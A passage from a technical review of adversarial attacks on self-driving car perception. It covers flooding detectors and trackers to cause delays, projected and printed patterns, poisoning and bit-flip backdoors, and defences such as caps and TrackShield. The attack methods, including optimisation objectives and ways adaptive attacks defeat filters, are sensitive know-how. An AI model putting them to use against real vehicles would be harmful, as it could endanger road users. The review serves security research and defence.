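| YOLOv8s, no attack | 52 | 1.5 ms | 12.8 ms | 100% |
| YOLOv8s, strongest version | 6,400 | 5.2 ms | 18.2 ms | 21% |
| YOLOv11s, no attack | 50 | 1.6 ms | 15.3 ms | 100% |
| YOLOv11s, strongest version | 7,500 | 6.4 ms | 20.9 ms | 9% |

On YOLOv5s, the strongest attack raised the number of candidates about 188-fold and the number of possible pairs about 36,000-fold. NMS took only 18 times as long, because a graphics card compares many pairs at once and part of the original 1.7 ms NMS time was probably fixed overhead. The total time rose only 2.7-fold, because NMS had been a small part of it and the neural network did no extra work. The paper's text reports a more than 300-fold increase in candidates and about 250% more time, but these larger figures do not match its table. On two other desktop cards, a slightly milder attack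 multiplied the total time by about 4.5, but the total stayed below 50 ms.

A car at 50 km/h travels 36 cm in the extra 26 ms. The same attack removed more than four in five of the original detections, which seems much more dangerous to anyone on the road. In practice, the strongest version of Groundswell is an evasion attack that also adds a modest delay. The stealthiest version keeps nearly two thirds of the detections but adds only 9 ms. Xia and colleagues judge the delays against a limit of 30 ms for highly automated driving, which only the strongest versions exceed. Gu and colleagues object that no single limit applies to all such vehicles.

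The tests were digital, but one suggests how real lighting might affect the attack. When Xia and colleagues darkened the images by a fifth of the full brightness range, the average number of candidates fell from about 15,500 to 6,100. When they optimised the perturbation over many brightness levels at once, it still produced about 9,600 candidates in the darker images. A sticker on a camera lens would also have to work despite glare, dirt and slight differences in camera angle between cars.

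### Projecting the pattern onto the street

A projector can put such a pattern into a real scene, but it can't project onto the sky, and the scene changes as the car moves. Muller, Song and colleagues, in *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*, designed an attack called DetStorm around these constraints. The researchers computed a universal pattern in advance for each of 119 kinds of surface. During the attack, the attacker films the scene, and a neural network divides the picture into zones such as road, wall, car and pedestrian. The software then fits the patterns to the zones, joins them into one image and projects it, updating it almost 29 times per second on average.

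DetStorm's objective also contains terms for the spacing and overlap of the false boxes, so that they survive three versions of NMS. All of the boxes survived all three, whereas the two less common versions removed 21% and 32% of the boxes created by *Phantom Sponges*.

The researchers carried out 34 attacks outdoors, 15 of them in daylight, while a person drove the test car through residential and commercial areas. They then parked the car and replayed the video through the perception software on five computers. The delay of up to 8.1 seconds reported in the paper's summary occurred on the Jetson Nano, a low-power board. On the car's own graphics card, the delay averaged 1.79 seconds and peaked at 3 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds normally. On the fastest card, it averaged 0.17 seconds and peaked at 0.56.

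Even these figures are far above Groundswell's. DetStorm's delays include the object tracker, which accounted for 42% of the total, about as much as NMS. When Xia and colleagues ran DetStorm's method digitally on their own card, without a tracker, it produced 19,800 candidates, but the total time was only 41 ms. The long delays therefore seem to depend heavily on the computer and the rest of the software, not just on the number of false boxes.

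DetStorm also needs a suitable location. The delay began to rise sharply only when the attacker could project onto about 60% of the camera's view. Even with 82% available, the attack produced only a fifth of the maximum number of false objects. The brightest parts of the pattern were on average 81% brighter than their surroundings, and the attacks worked at up to 8 metres. An attacker could find these conditions where a car pulls up to a garage at night, but not on a motorway.

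To study the consequences safely, Muller and colleagues ran Autoware in the CARLA simulator, where the car approached a stopped vehicle blocking a junction. The camera-based perception failed to report the obstacle whenever the delay reached 0.27 seconds. In clear weather the LiDAR detected it at the last moment and the car braked at 8 m/s², close to an emergency stop. In rain, noise hid the obstacle from the LiDAR as well, and the car crashed every time. This was a single scenario, and a car with more distance to spare could tolerate a longer delay.

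DetStorm's patterns did not cause delays on any detector other than the one they were made for, not even on a larger or smaller version of YOLOv5. But in 63% of the cases, patterns used on a different detector suppressed real objects and their tracks, so an attacker who guesses the wrong model may still make the car miss something.

### Point clouds, poisoned training and flipped bits

The running time of a LiDAR detector also depends on the scene. Before the neural network can run, software has to organise the cloud of points, and these steps involve abrupt decisions that have no useful gradient. SlowLiDAR, a 2023 attack, replaces the steps with smooth approximations during optimisation, which let the attacker calculate how small changes to the point cloud would affect running time. According to Gu and colleagues, its designers call it the first systematic attack on the availability of LiDAR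 detection. It slowed six popular LiDAR pipelines with changes too small to notice, but only in digital tests. A real attacker would have to alter the measured positions of points by firing laser pulses at the sensor or placing objects in the scene, which is much less precise.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, so that the finished detector behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in the picture. Gu and colleagues describe a backdoor whose trigger makes the detector send many more boxes to NMS. The detector's accuracy on ordinary images stays the same, so normal accuracy tests would not reveal the backdoor. A related method, sponge poisoning, makes a model use more energy on every input. In simulations of a specialised chip, it raised the energy use of image classifiers by up to 57% when the attacker controlled 5 to 15% of the training updates.

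An attacker can also change the finished model in memory by exploiting Rowhammer, a known weakness of memory chips in which a program accesses certain rows so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. In *Bit-Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection*, Sistla, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for the few bits that would do the most damage if flipped. They calculated which of the model's internal numbers most affected the confidence of background boxes, and changed mainly the most significant bits of those numbers.

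Flipping 31 bits raised the number of candidates that YOLOv3 passed to NMS from 125 to 38,457 per image, and the average delay from 3.5 to 71.6 ms. With more flips, but still fewer than 100, the delay rose by up to 100 ms in some cases. On driving images, 6 to 31 flips led to a delay of 6 to 18 ms, depending on the YOLO version. The method transferred better than the image attacks. When the researchers flipped 50 to 70 bits in similar places in other YOLO versions, without optimising again, the delay still grew 2- to 13-fold.

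The attacker needs to run a program on the same computer and find the model in its memory. Sistla and colleagues did not cover the practical implementation. Someone with that access could also slow the chain through the shared cache or memory, as the previous section described. The advantage of flipping bits is that it affects every image until the software reloads the model.

### Would any of this delay a real car?

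Monteuuis and colleagues presented the main challenge to this line of research in *Latency NMS Attacks*, at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They conclude that the attacks are "just fantasy" in their current form. They built a test framework called EVADE and applied it to four attacks with public code: Daedalus, *Phantom Sponges*, its successor *Beyond PhantomSponges*, and *Overload*. According to Gu and colleagues, the tests covered seven hardware platforms, 15 YOLO models, three image datasets and 114 sets of adversarial images.

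The attacks did not transfer between versions or sizes of YOLO. They still worked when the same model was converted to a different file format, and *Overload* still worked after a conversion to lower-precision numbers. The two universal perturbations failed on images from another dataset, even when both datasets showed driving scenes, which is a serious problem because their main attraction is that one pattern works everywhere. The attacker thus needs the exact model and a good idea of what the camera will see. Xia and colleagues answer that many models are public, so anyone attacking a car that runs Autoware with a standard YOLOv5 could download the same weights. This is true of research vehicles and some small operators, but it helps much less against a manufacturer that trains its own detector and keeps it secret.

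Monteuuis and colleagues estimated the delay by measuring how long NMS took on each platform for different numbers of synthetic boxes. They compared these times with budgets of 100 to 500 ms for applications that use the detections. On a GPU, the detector cannot produce enough candidates to push NMS past these budgets. YOLOv5 can pass on about 25,000 candidates, while YOLOv8, which proposes one box per grid cell instead of three, can pass on only about 8,000. On a CPU, YOLOv5's candidates were enough to cause a 2-second delay, but with YOLOv8's the delay stayed under 500 ms.

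Groundswell's figures also support this, since its strongest version added less than 6 ms to either of the newer detectors. But *Overload*'s 210 ms on the Jetson NX is above the lower end of EVADE's budgets, so a slow enough computer with an old enough detector may still be vulnerable. The budgets also apply to NMS alone, and a chain that has already used most of its time has less slack than they allow, as the deadline formula in the previous section shows.

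EVADE did not include DetStorm because, according to Gu and colleagues, it had no public code, although the DetStorm paper links to a code repository. Monteuuis and colleagues argue that DetStorm inherits the weaknesses of *Phantom Sponges*. DetStorm's own results support them on transfer, but the replayed recordings from the test car are evidence against them on delay, at least for that car's computer and tracker.

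Gu and colleagues also object to how EVADE judged its defences, which was mainly by the number of boxes left after NMS. The most striking result came from lowering the YOLO software's limit on this number from its usual 300 to 10. Under attack, the count fell from between 152 and 300 boxes to between 6 and 8, compared with 5 for normal images. But the software applies the limit after NMS has finished, so the low count does not show that NMS became any faster. NMS could compare 180 million pairs and the software would still report no more than ten boxes.

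The objection is right, but most of the study is still valid. The transfer results do not depend on that limit, and the timing argument correctly uses the number of boxes that enter NMS. Together, EVADE and Groundswell's measurements indicate that flooding NMS alone is unlikely to dangerously delay a car that runs a recent detector on a capable GPU. EVADE provides less evidence about older detectors, NMS on an ordinary processor, or stages after NMS that also have to handle the false boxes.

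### Limits before and after NMS

The setting that EVADE tested is an emission cap, which limits the items leaving a stage. An admission cap, which limits the items entering a stage, would pass only the few thousand highest-confidence candidates to NMS. If 3,000 candidates enter instead of 19,000, the number of possible pairs falls from 180 million to 4.5 million. Like the limits on the cloud queue, this cap does not depend on detecting an attack.

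The YOLO software that EVADE tested has an admission cap of 30,000, but Gu and colleagues point out that this is more than the models can produce, so the cap never takes effect. When Muller and colleagues tried lower caps against DetStorm, values between 5,000 and 20,000 made little difference, but the delay began to drop rapidly at 3,000. The normal driving images in the Groundswell tests averaged only 50 to 101 candidates, which suggests that a much lower cap would rarely affect ordinary driving. However, a crowded crossing needs a higher cap than an average scene, and a detector that also counts people in crowds needs an even higher one.

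Muller and colleagues nevertheless reject the low cap as a defence, because an attacker could fill the list with false boxes that have higher confidence than the real ones, and the detector would then lose the real objects. This adaptive attack would be more demanding than *Phantom Sponges*, Groundswell or DetStorm, whose objectives stop raising a box's confidence once it reaches the threshold. Under those attacks, a cyclist detected with a confidence of 0.8 would still rank ahead of thousands of false boxes at 0.25. *Overload*'s objective keeps raising confidence past the threshold, so its false boxes could rank higher. Even if false boxes displaced the real ones, the cap would still limit the delay. The car would then face an evasion attack, which is no less dangerous, but other sensors might detect the missing objects.

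Raising the confidence threshold is a worse option. In the DetStorm tests, a threshold of 0.4 removed a third of the real detections, and 0.5 removed 71%.

An emission cap does not reduce the work inside the YOLO software's version of NMS, which completes all its comparisons before shortening the list. If the software instead stopped as soon as it had kept enough boxes, keeping 300 out of 19,000 would take at most about 5.7 million comparisons. The cap still helps the next stage, the object tracker, by limiting how many new detections it receives per frame. However, it does not limit the records the tracker has already accumulated, which attacks can also exploit, even when the detector has no NMS.

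### Training the detector to reject false boxes

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data so that the model learns to answer correctly despite the perturbation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted it to latency attacks in *Can't Slow Me Down*. They first measured processing time on different hardware and found that the bottleneck was the overlap calculations on small embedded GPUs, and data transfer between the GPU and the main processor on desktop GPUs. From such measurements, they derived the number of candidates each device can handle in the time available per frame and used it as a training target.

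They also noticed that creating a false object takes a weaker perturbation on empty background than on top of a real object, so their method concentrates the training attacks on the background. It uses the detector's objectness score, which estimates how likely a box is to contain any object, as the training signal because latency attacks mainly raise this score.

On a Jetson Orin NX, the retrained detector processed 43 frames per second under attack, compared with 13 without the defence. However, retraining lowered accuracy when there was no attack. For the small YOLOv5 on driving images, the standard accuracy score fell by almost a third, from 50.7 to 34.6. Under two of the attacks, the retrained model scored between 25 and 29, while the ordinary one scored below 8. On a dataset of everyday photographs, the loss without an attack was much smaller, from 73.3 to 68.9.

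Few manufacturers would accept such a loss in every mile of normal driving to protect against an attack that may never come. Retraining might not stop the attack either, since Muller and colleagues argue that an attacker who obtains the retrained model can compute new patterns for it. The defence would still work if those patterns produced too few candidates to overload the hardware.

### Cleaning the image first

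Other defences try to remove the perturbation before the detector sees it. The EVADE tests included PDM-Pure, an image purifier built on an image-generating diffusion model. It adds noise to the image and then reconstructs a clean version, which tends to destroy finely tuned patterns. On the smallest YOLOv8 model, the four attacks left between 152 and 300 boxes after NMS. PDM-Pure reduced this to 5 for every attack, the same number as for normal images.

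JPEG compression did almost as well on that model, except against *Overload*, which still left 55 boxes. On the smallest YOLOv12, Daedalus left 64. JPEG is attractive because it needs little computation and some cameras already apply it. A diffusion model would have to process every frame, so it might use up the spare computing time it was meant to protect. Both results count boxes after NMS, like EVADE's other figures. That measure is less misleading here, because a filter that acts before the detector probably also reduces the number of candidates.

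Resizing the image also disturbs the pattern. *Beyond PhantomSponges* includes a defence of this kind, and Gu and colleagues report that it cut NMS time on an attacked YOLOv5 model by 90%. Unlike the box counts, this figure measures time directly.

The EVADE tests did not include adaptive attacks on PDM-Pure or JPEG, and such attacks have defeated other cleaning methods. Muller and colleagues found three simple blurring filters that removed more than half of DetStorm's false objects while keeping at least 70% of the real ones. They then included the filters in the optimisation so that the new patterns would still work after blurring, and the new patterns evaded the filters every time. Adaptive attacks also defeated all twelve filters in the GateDrain experiments, including random resizing, although those attacks targeted a cloud-offloading decision.

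Another defence, checking the detector's output for implausible objects, can recognise the attack too late to prevent a collision. Muller and colleagues tried PercepGuard, which tests whether each object moves the way its class should and treats a "pedestrian" that moves like a car as suspicious. PercepGuard recognised the DetStorm attack, which they had not designed to evade it. But PercepGuard can only start once the detections arrive, and by then the 0.27-second delay in the simulated junction had made the collision unavoidable.

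## Flooding the object tracker

The object tracker keeps records, called tracks, from earlier frames. Limiting the number of boxes the detector outputs per frame does not limit the number of tracks, so a few hundred false boxes per frame can add up to thousands of false tracks.

### How a tracker works

Most driving systems, including Apollo and Autoware, use tracking by detection, in which a detector finds the objects in each frame and separate software links them over time. For every new frame, a typical tracker follows these steps:

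1. It predicts where each known object should be now. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, usually does this on the assumption that the object keeps its speed and direction.
2. It compares every prediction with every new detection and enters a cost in a table. The cost is low if the two boxes overlap well or, in some trackers, if the objects look alike.
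3. It pairs tracks with detections so that the total cost is as low as possible, and updates each paired track.
4. It opens a tentative track for each detection left over, and confirms the track if the object appears again in the next frame or so.
5. It marks unpaired tracks as lost, and deletes a lost track after a set number of frames, commonly 30.

The table has one entry for each combination of track and detection, so 20 tracks and 20 detections give 400 entries. If an attack raises the number of detections to 500, the table grows to 10,000 entries. If those detections then become tracks, a later table has 520 × 500 = 260,000 entries. The running time of the pairing step can grow even faster, in the worst case with the cube of the number of tracks or detections, whichever is larger.

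Trackers keep lost tracks so that a cyclist who passes behind a van, for example, does not reappear as a new object with no known speed. Keeping them also makes it harder to hide an object. The survey by Gu and colleagues cites a study in which an attack on the detector might need to succeed more than 98% of the time to change the tracker's results. Deleting lost tracks sooner would weaken this protection.

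But the same rule lets false tracks accumulate. If the detector can pass on 500 boxes per frame and a track survives for 30 frames without a match, up to about 15,000 false tracks can build up. These tracks also outlast the attack. If a short attack leaves 1,500 of them and the detector then returns to its usual 20 detections, the table still has about 30,000 entries instead of 400 until the false tracks expire. The tracker counts frames, not seconds, so expiry takes one second at 30 frames per second but three seconds if the overloaded chain needs 100 ms per frame.

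### Keeping false tracks alive

*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents the first attack designed to exploit this backlog. The perturbation creates false boxes in one part of the image until the tracker has opened tracks for them. It then moves to another part, where the new boxes don't match existing tracks, so the tracker opens more. Before the first tracks expire, the attack briefly recreates their boxes to keep them open. The number of tracks keeps rising even though the detector never exceeds its limit on boxes per frame.

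The researchers tested four trackers on two video datasets and three desktop graphics cards. The slowdowns quoted earlier, 453.8 times for tracking and 28.4 times for the whole camera chain, are averages over the 24 combinations. One tracker, FairMOT, had extreme slowdowns on one dataset. Excluding those three results, one per graphics card, lowers the tracking average to about 210 times.

The delays in milliseconds are more informative. On one of the cards, a chain with YOLOv5 and SORT, a simple and widely used tracker, took 1,082 ms per frame under SlowTrack and 411 ms under *Overload*, the earlier attack on NMS. BoT-SORT had the smallest relative slowdown in tracking but the longest delay, 4,101 ms, because it was slow to begin with.

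Ma and colleagues ran Apollo in the driving simulator LGSVL to see what such delays could do to a car. In one scenario another vehicle changed lanes near the car, and in the other the car approached a junction with a stop sign. Under their attack, the car crashed in 95% of the runs on average, compared with about 30% for *Overload* and *Phantom Sponges* and none without an attack. The averages cover all four trackers, with ten runs for each tracker and scenario.

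However, the researchers measured the delays on recorded video and then delayed Apollo's perception results by the same amount, so the simulated car never processed an attacked image. The crash rate therefore shows that delays of this length are dangerous, but not that SlowTrack would cause a crash. In a real attack, the planner would also receive false objects and might brake for them.

SlowTrack also requires access to the detector's internals and control over the image file, and its changes are tailored to the video. A version that changed only a patch of the image worked about as well in a digital test, but the researchers say it is unclear whether the attack would work in the physical world.

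### Projecting the attack in a car park

About six months later, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a projector in *SlowPerception*. Projected light covers only part of the camera's view, so dividing that area into regions, as SlowTrack does, would leave too few false boxes in each. They instead computed several universal patterns that produce boxes of different shapes, some wide and some tall. The tracker does not match a tall box to the track of a wide one, so projecting a different pattern onto the same wall can create another set of tracks.

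This also keeps most of the false tracks out of the tracker's output, because at any moment most of them are lost tracks, which the tracker stores but does not report to the planner. In one digital comparison, the tracker reported an average of 3.9 objects per frame under the new method and 13.2 under SlowTrack's, although the total number of tracks was about the same. The car has fewer false objects to brake for, so it is more likely to keep driving while its data gets older.

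The published results come from three separate tests:

| Test | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driving datasets | Added simulated projections to recorded video | 8.26 s average delay |
| Car park | Filmed real projections from a car's viewpoint, then ran the video through the perception software | 2.5 s average delay, from 0.8 to 5.7 s |
| Driving simulators | Delayed the perception results by the average measured for one tracker | Crash or stop-sign violation in 97% of runs |

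In the car park, the tracker caused 99% of the delay. Projected versions of *Phantom Sponges* and SlowTrack caused average delays of only about 0.25 and 0.28 seconds. The videos showed a left turn and a U-turn, slow manoeuvres like those a car makes when parking itself.

The simulated car drove at 25 to 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), although the researchers had filmed the projections in a car park. Its tracking results arrived about 0.9 seconds late, the average delay for OC-SORT, the fastest of the three trackers. The car crashed in 93% of the lane-change runs and ran the stop sign in all of the stop-sign runs. Gu and colleagues combine these results into a 97% collision rate, but half of the runs tested for stop-sign violations, not collisions. No real vehicle was driven under the attack, which Ma and colleagues attribute to cost and safety.

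The same patterns worked against all three trackers, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one a car uses. But the patterns didn't transfer reliably between detectors. Those made for YOLOv5 caused no meaningful delay on YOLOv3 or YOLOv4. Patterns designed on YOLOv4 and YOLOv5 together slowed both, but took only 0.025 seconds to process on YOLOv3. The researchers present this combined design as a black-box attack, yet it failed on the one detector they had left out. An attacker would probably have the same problem with a manufacturer's private detector.

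### Detectors without NMS

Some recent detectors are trained to produce one box per object, so they do not need NMS. They evaluate a fixed number of candidate objects per frame (8,400 in YOLOv10 and YOLO26, 300 in RT-DETR), so an attacker cannot add to their work by creating false boxes. But the number of candidates that pass the confidence threshold still varies, and the tracker has to process all of them.

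In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of an attack that raises the confidence of as many boxes as possible and spreads them across the image, since boxes close together may end up as a single track. They computed a universal perturbation for each detector and tested it on 593 new frames from a driving dataset, using a Jetson AGX Orin board.

The detectors' own running time stayed within 1% of normal. The table shows how much the attack slowed the detector and tracker combined, and how many frames missed the 33 ms deadline, which is the time available for each frame at 30 frames per second. The limits of 8/255 and 32/255 cap how much the attack could change any pixel value.

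| Detector | Tracker | Slowdown at 8/255 | Missed at 8/255 | Slowdown at 32/255 | Missed at 32/255 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| YOLOv10 | ByteTrack | 1.47× | 0% | 6.90× | 62% |
| YOLOv10 | OC-SORT | 2.11× | 0% | 13.54× | 100% |
| YOLO26 | ByteTrack | 1.18× | 0% | 3.10× | 0% |
| YOLO26 | OC-SORT | 1.37× | 0% | 5.09× | 72% |
| RT-DETR | ByteTrack | 1.09× | 0% | 1.90× | 26% |
| RT-DETR | OC-SORT | 1.11× | 0% | 2.19× | 78% |

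At 8/255, the usual limit in such research, the attack was harmless by this measure with either tracker. With YOLOv10 and ByteTrack, 99% of frames took no more than about 10 ms. The severe delays required changes four times as large, which are much easier to see. Even in the worst case, 99% of frames finished within 109 ms, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.5 metres. This delay would rarely determine whether a car hits someone, although later stages also need time and a system with little spare time could fall behind.

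The number of missed deadlines can be a misleading measure of an attack's effect, as BoT-SORT shows. This tracker can correct for camera movement, a step that takes 12 to 21 ms regardless of the detector's output. With YOLOv10, it missed 12% of deadlines at a perturbation limit of 8/255, but it also missed 7% at 4/255, where the attack slowed the chain by only 1%.

TrackFlood is a digital attack, so the attacker must alter the image between the camera and the detector. Many of its false objects were things like chairs, umbrellas and a dining table. A driving system that discards such classes before tracking would remove part of the flood, though an attacker could try to produce false cars and pedestrians instead. Gu and colleagues did not test this.

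### Trackers with a fixed number of places

Some newer trackers combine detection and tracking in one neural network. They carry a learned record of each object, called a query, from frame to frame, and can hold only a fixed number of queries. This limit bounds the computation, but it also means a false object can take the place of a real one.

In *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked five such trackers on videos of pedestrians. One attack filled the available places with convincing false objects. For the tracker CO-MOT, this lowered a standard accuracy score from 58.2 to 37.3 out of 100. Daedalus, the older method of flooding a detector with false boxes, lowered it to 40.0.

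The queries can also carry the effects of an attack into later frames. In one example, the researchers altered one frame of a video. The tracker MeMOTR lost every pedestrian in the next frame and only began to track them again 15 frames after the attack, although every later frame was unaltered. At 30 frames per second, that is half a second without any tracked objects. The attack was digital, and computing it took about 3 seconds per frame on a desktop graphics card. The researchers also optimised blur and coloured stripes to imitate interference with a camera, but only in simulation.

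### Limits inside the tracker

Ma and colleagues suggest limiting the number of tracks but warn that a low limit could exclude real objects, and they did not test the idea. They did test several image filters, some of which reduced the number of false tracks to around 500, but adaptive attacks largely reversed this reduction.

*TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) adds caps to ByteTrack, which processes each frame in three rounds. ByteTrack first matches tracks with high-confidence detections, then with weaker ones, and finally deals with tentative tracks. The caps limit how many tracks and how many detections enter each round. The researchers set them slightly above the level that 99% of normal frames stayed under. In the main test, this allowed at most 24 × 20 + 4 × 19 + 2 × 4 = 564 comparisons per frame, however many false objects the attacker created.

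A monitor also checks whether the number of tracks, the number of new tracks and the share of successful matches are unusual for the scene. If they are, TrackShield limits how many new tracks can open. If the anomaly appears in three of the last five frames, it deletes tracks that are new or poorly matched. The researchers ran a version of SlowTrack against these defences on a Jetson AGX Orin. The detector alone took so long that even normal frames missed a 33 ms deadline, so the researchers used a 50 ms deadline.

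| Condition | Average number of tracks | Tracking time | Missed deadlines |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No attack, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.90 ms | 100% |
| Attack, monitor and its responses only | 365.0 | 44.18 ms | 100% |
| Attack, caps only | 489.7 | 12.62 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full TrackShield | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 0.7% |

The caps reduced tracking time the most, but they left many false tracks in storage. ByteTrack never deleted some of the tracks that the caps excluded from matching, so their number kept growing. The full version avoided this by deleting tracks, and it processed almost every frame on time.

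TrackShield left only 1.8 tracks, far fewer than the normal 20.5, so it had removed real objects too. While the anomaly lasts, it deletes every new track, including those of real pedestrians. In a separate accuracy test, the attacked tracker missed 8,263 of 12,075 real boxes without a defence and 12,047 with one, while false boxes fell from 189,508 to 36. The planner would thus receive an almost empty list on time and could treat the road as empty.

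Gu and colleagues argue that a timely result, even a poor one, still lets monitoring and fallback systems respond. That is reasonable if TrackShield's alarm reaches those systems along with the object list. Without the alarm, the defence could prevent a delay that a watchdog timer would detect, but leave objects off the list, which the timer would not detect.

On normal video, TrackShield lowered tracking accuracy by about one point and added about 1 ms per frame. But the alarm threshold needs careful adjustment. At a more sensitive setting, the monitor flagged nearly every normal frame as an attack, and the accuracy score fell from 57.6 to 17.4. In one test video at the default setting, the attack raised the number of tracks only from 41.5 to 50.2 and barely slowed the chain, yet TrackShield cut the number to 4. An attacker who wants the car to lose track of people might therefore need only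 a weak flood that triggers the defence.

The caps also don't limit processing that happens before they apply. Some trackers use re-identification, in which a neural network computes a description of each detection's appearance so that the tracker can recognise the object later. When the researchers added similar limits to a version of BoT-SORT with this feature, tracking time under attack fell from 26.65 seconds to 10.94. Re-identification accounted for about 10.85 of the remaining seconds because it processed every false detection before the caps applied.

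Gu and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks. An attacker who knows the caps cannot push the number of comparisons above them, but could target re-identification or another uncapped step, or try to stay below the monitor's threshold. However, the attack Gu and colleagues used could change the image by any amount, which made it stronger in that respect than most attacks in the literature.

### A simpler cap in front of the tracker

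TrackFlood includes a defence that ranks detections by confidence and passes only a fixed number to the tracker. Because it runs before the tracker, it also limits re-identification. Gu and colleagues tested it with ByteTrack at a perturbation size of 8/255 and counted how many detections it would keep in unaltered images.

With RT-DETR, which normally reports about 23 objects per frame, a cap of 10 reduced the slowdown from 1.08 to 1.01 times but kept only 42% of the normal detections. A cap of 40 kept 97% and made almost no difference to the slowdown. With YOLO26, which reports about 6 objects per frame, a cap of 5 kept 67% and reduced the slowdown from 1.17 to 1.03 times. A cap of 10 kept 95% and reduced the slowdown to 1.10 times.

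The tighter caps are a poor choice here because the attack had not caused any missed deadlines. They would make the car less safe by discarding more than half of the detections in every frame of normal driving, to save 7% of the running time during an attack. The count includes the detector's mistakes as well as correct detections, so some of the loss may be harmless. But a distant or partly hidden pedestrian may also have a low confidence score, and would then be among the first detections discarded.

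A looser cap makes more sense against a stronger flood. At an attack strength of 32/255, YOLOv10 output an average of 238 objects per frame, versus about 6 in normal images. A cap of 40 would block most of that flood and rarely affect normal driving, at least on scenes like these, but the researchers did not test caps at this strength. They note that false objects could outrank real ones, as with a cap before NMS.

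Even with a cap of 40 per frame, about 1,200 false tracks could build up over 30 frames, so the tracker would still need its own limits. Gu and colleagues describe their cap and TrackShield as complementary but have not tested them together on detectors without NMS.

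## Hiding and faking signs, lanes and road users

Flooding a detector with false boxes can push real objects off its list, but an attacker can make the car misread the road without a flood. A single printed pattern may remove a stop sign from the detector's output or add one that does not exist.

### Making a printed pattern work on the road

Attackers usually design printed patterns with expectation over transformation, the technique introduced earlier, which optimises a pattern's average success over simulated changes in distance, angle and light. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, write the objective as

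p* = argmax_p E_{x∼X, t∼T} [ P( y | A(x, t, p) ) ]

Here p is the pattern and x is a road image from a collection X. The variable t is a random change to the pattern from a set T, such as a new size, position, rotation or distortion. The function A pastes the changed pattern into the image, and P is the probability that the detector then reports y, the answer the attacker wants. E averages this probability over the images and changes, and argmax selects the pattern with the highest average. To hide an object, the attacker instead minimises the detector's confidence in it.

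The optimisation can start from a grey square or an ordinary picture. In each round, the software pastes the pattern into a training image, runs the detector, measures how far the output is from y, and uses the gradient to adjust the pattern's pixels. The attacker can add further aims. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues wanted a fake stop sign that looked like a red camellia, so they also penalised any difference from a picture of the flower. Some attacks penalise colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

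Simulated changes never cover everything that happens on a road. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (Etim, 2024) reports that Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), an early attack on signs, therefore also used photographs of real signs taken from different angles and distances and in different light. A respectable average success rate can also hide failures at some distances, as when a pattern nearly always works at 25 metres but almost never at 17.

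### Two kinds of attack and their early history

A hiding attack makes a vehicle's detector miss a real object, while an appearing attack makes it detect one that isn't there. To hide a sign, the attacker normally has to tamper with the sign itself, but a fake can go on a billboard, the back of a van or a T-shirt. Other attacks make the detector mistake one sign for another, such as a 30 km/h limit for an 80 km/h limit.

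RP2, the best-known early attack on signs, misled sign classifiers in 2018 with printed black-and-white stickers. In 2019 Tencent's Keen Security Lab reported that small stickers on the road had led a Tesla on Autopilot to steer towards the opposite lane in a controlled test. A year later, researchers at McAfee put a strip of tape on a 35 mph sign, and the Mobileye cameras in two 2016 Teslas read it as 85.

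Projecting or displaying phantom objects is simpler still, because the images need no optimisation. The detector recognises a picture of a pedestrian as a pedestrian, and a single camera frame may not reveal that the figure is flat. Gupta and Passerone describe attacks that use electronic displays to show fake pedestrians, vehicles or speed limits, which can cause emergency braking or speeding. A drone's projector or a digital billboard can also create phantom lanes, according to *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025).

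### Thirty tests on four commercial cars

The early demonstrations each involved one or two vehicles, or none. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. By agreement with the manufacturers, the researchers do not say which four they tested, only that all are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

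The researchers focused on hiding attacks and chose RP2, SIB and FTE, the three that had already transferred between models in physical tests. None had public code, so they rebuilt all three with advice from the original designers, and roughly matched or exceeded the published success rates. They optimised each attack on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six patterns for a stop sign and six for a 25 mph speed limit sign. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both. With six patterns for each of these five pairs of car and sign, there were 30 combinations.

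The tests took place on the empty roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph, with three drives per combination. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack had no effect. The two successful attacks were RP2 optimised on Faster R-CNN and SIB optimised on YOLOv5. Both hid the stop sign on all three drives from the car that recognised both kinds of sign.

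The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of transfer to other models. The published rates did not predict which attack would do best. FTE had the highest published rate, 89.8%, and had once fooled an unnamed commercial vehicle, but it failed in all ten of its combinations. RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, but produced one of the two successes.

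Three drives can identify an attack that always works but may miss one that works occasionally. A pattern that hid the sign on one approach in five would fail on all three drives about half the time. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems generous, because the estimate counts every sale by all five candidate brands, while the tests covered only one model from each of four brands.

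### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

To find out why so many attacks failed, the researchers stopped each car in front of a sign for one to three seconds, removed the sign, waited 20 to 60 seconds and drove past the empty spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An object tracker typically keeps an object it no longer detects for at most three seconds, so these three cars evidently store a detected sign with its position until they have passed it.

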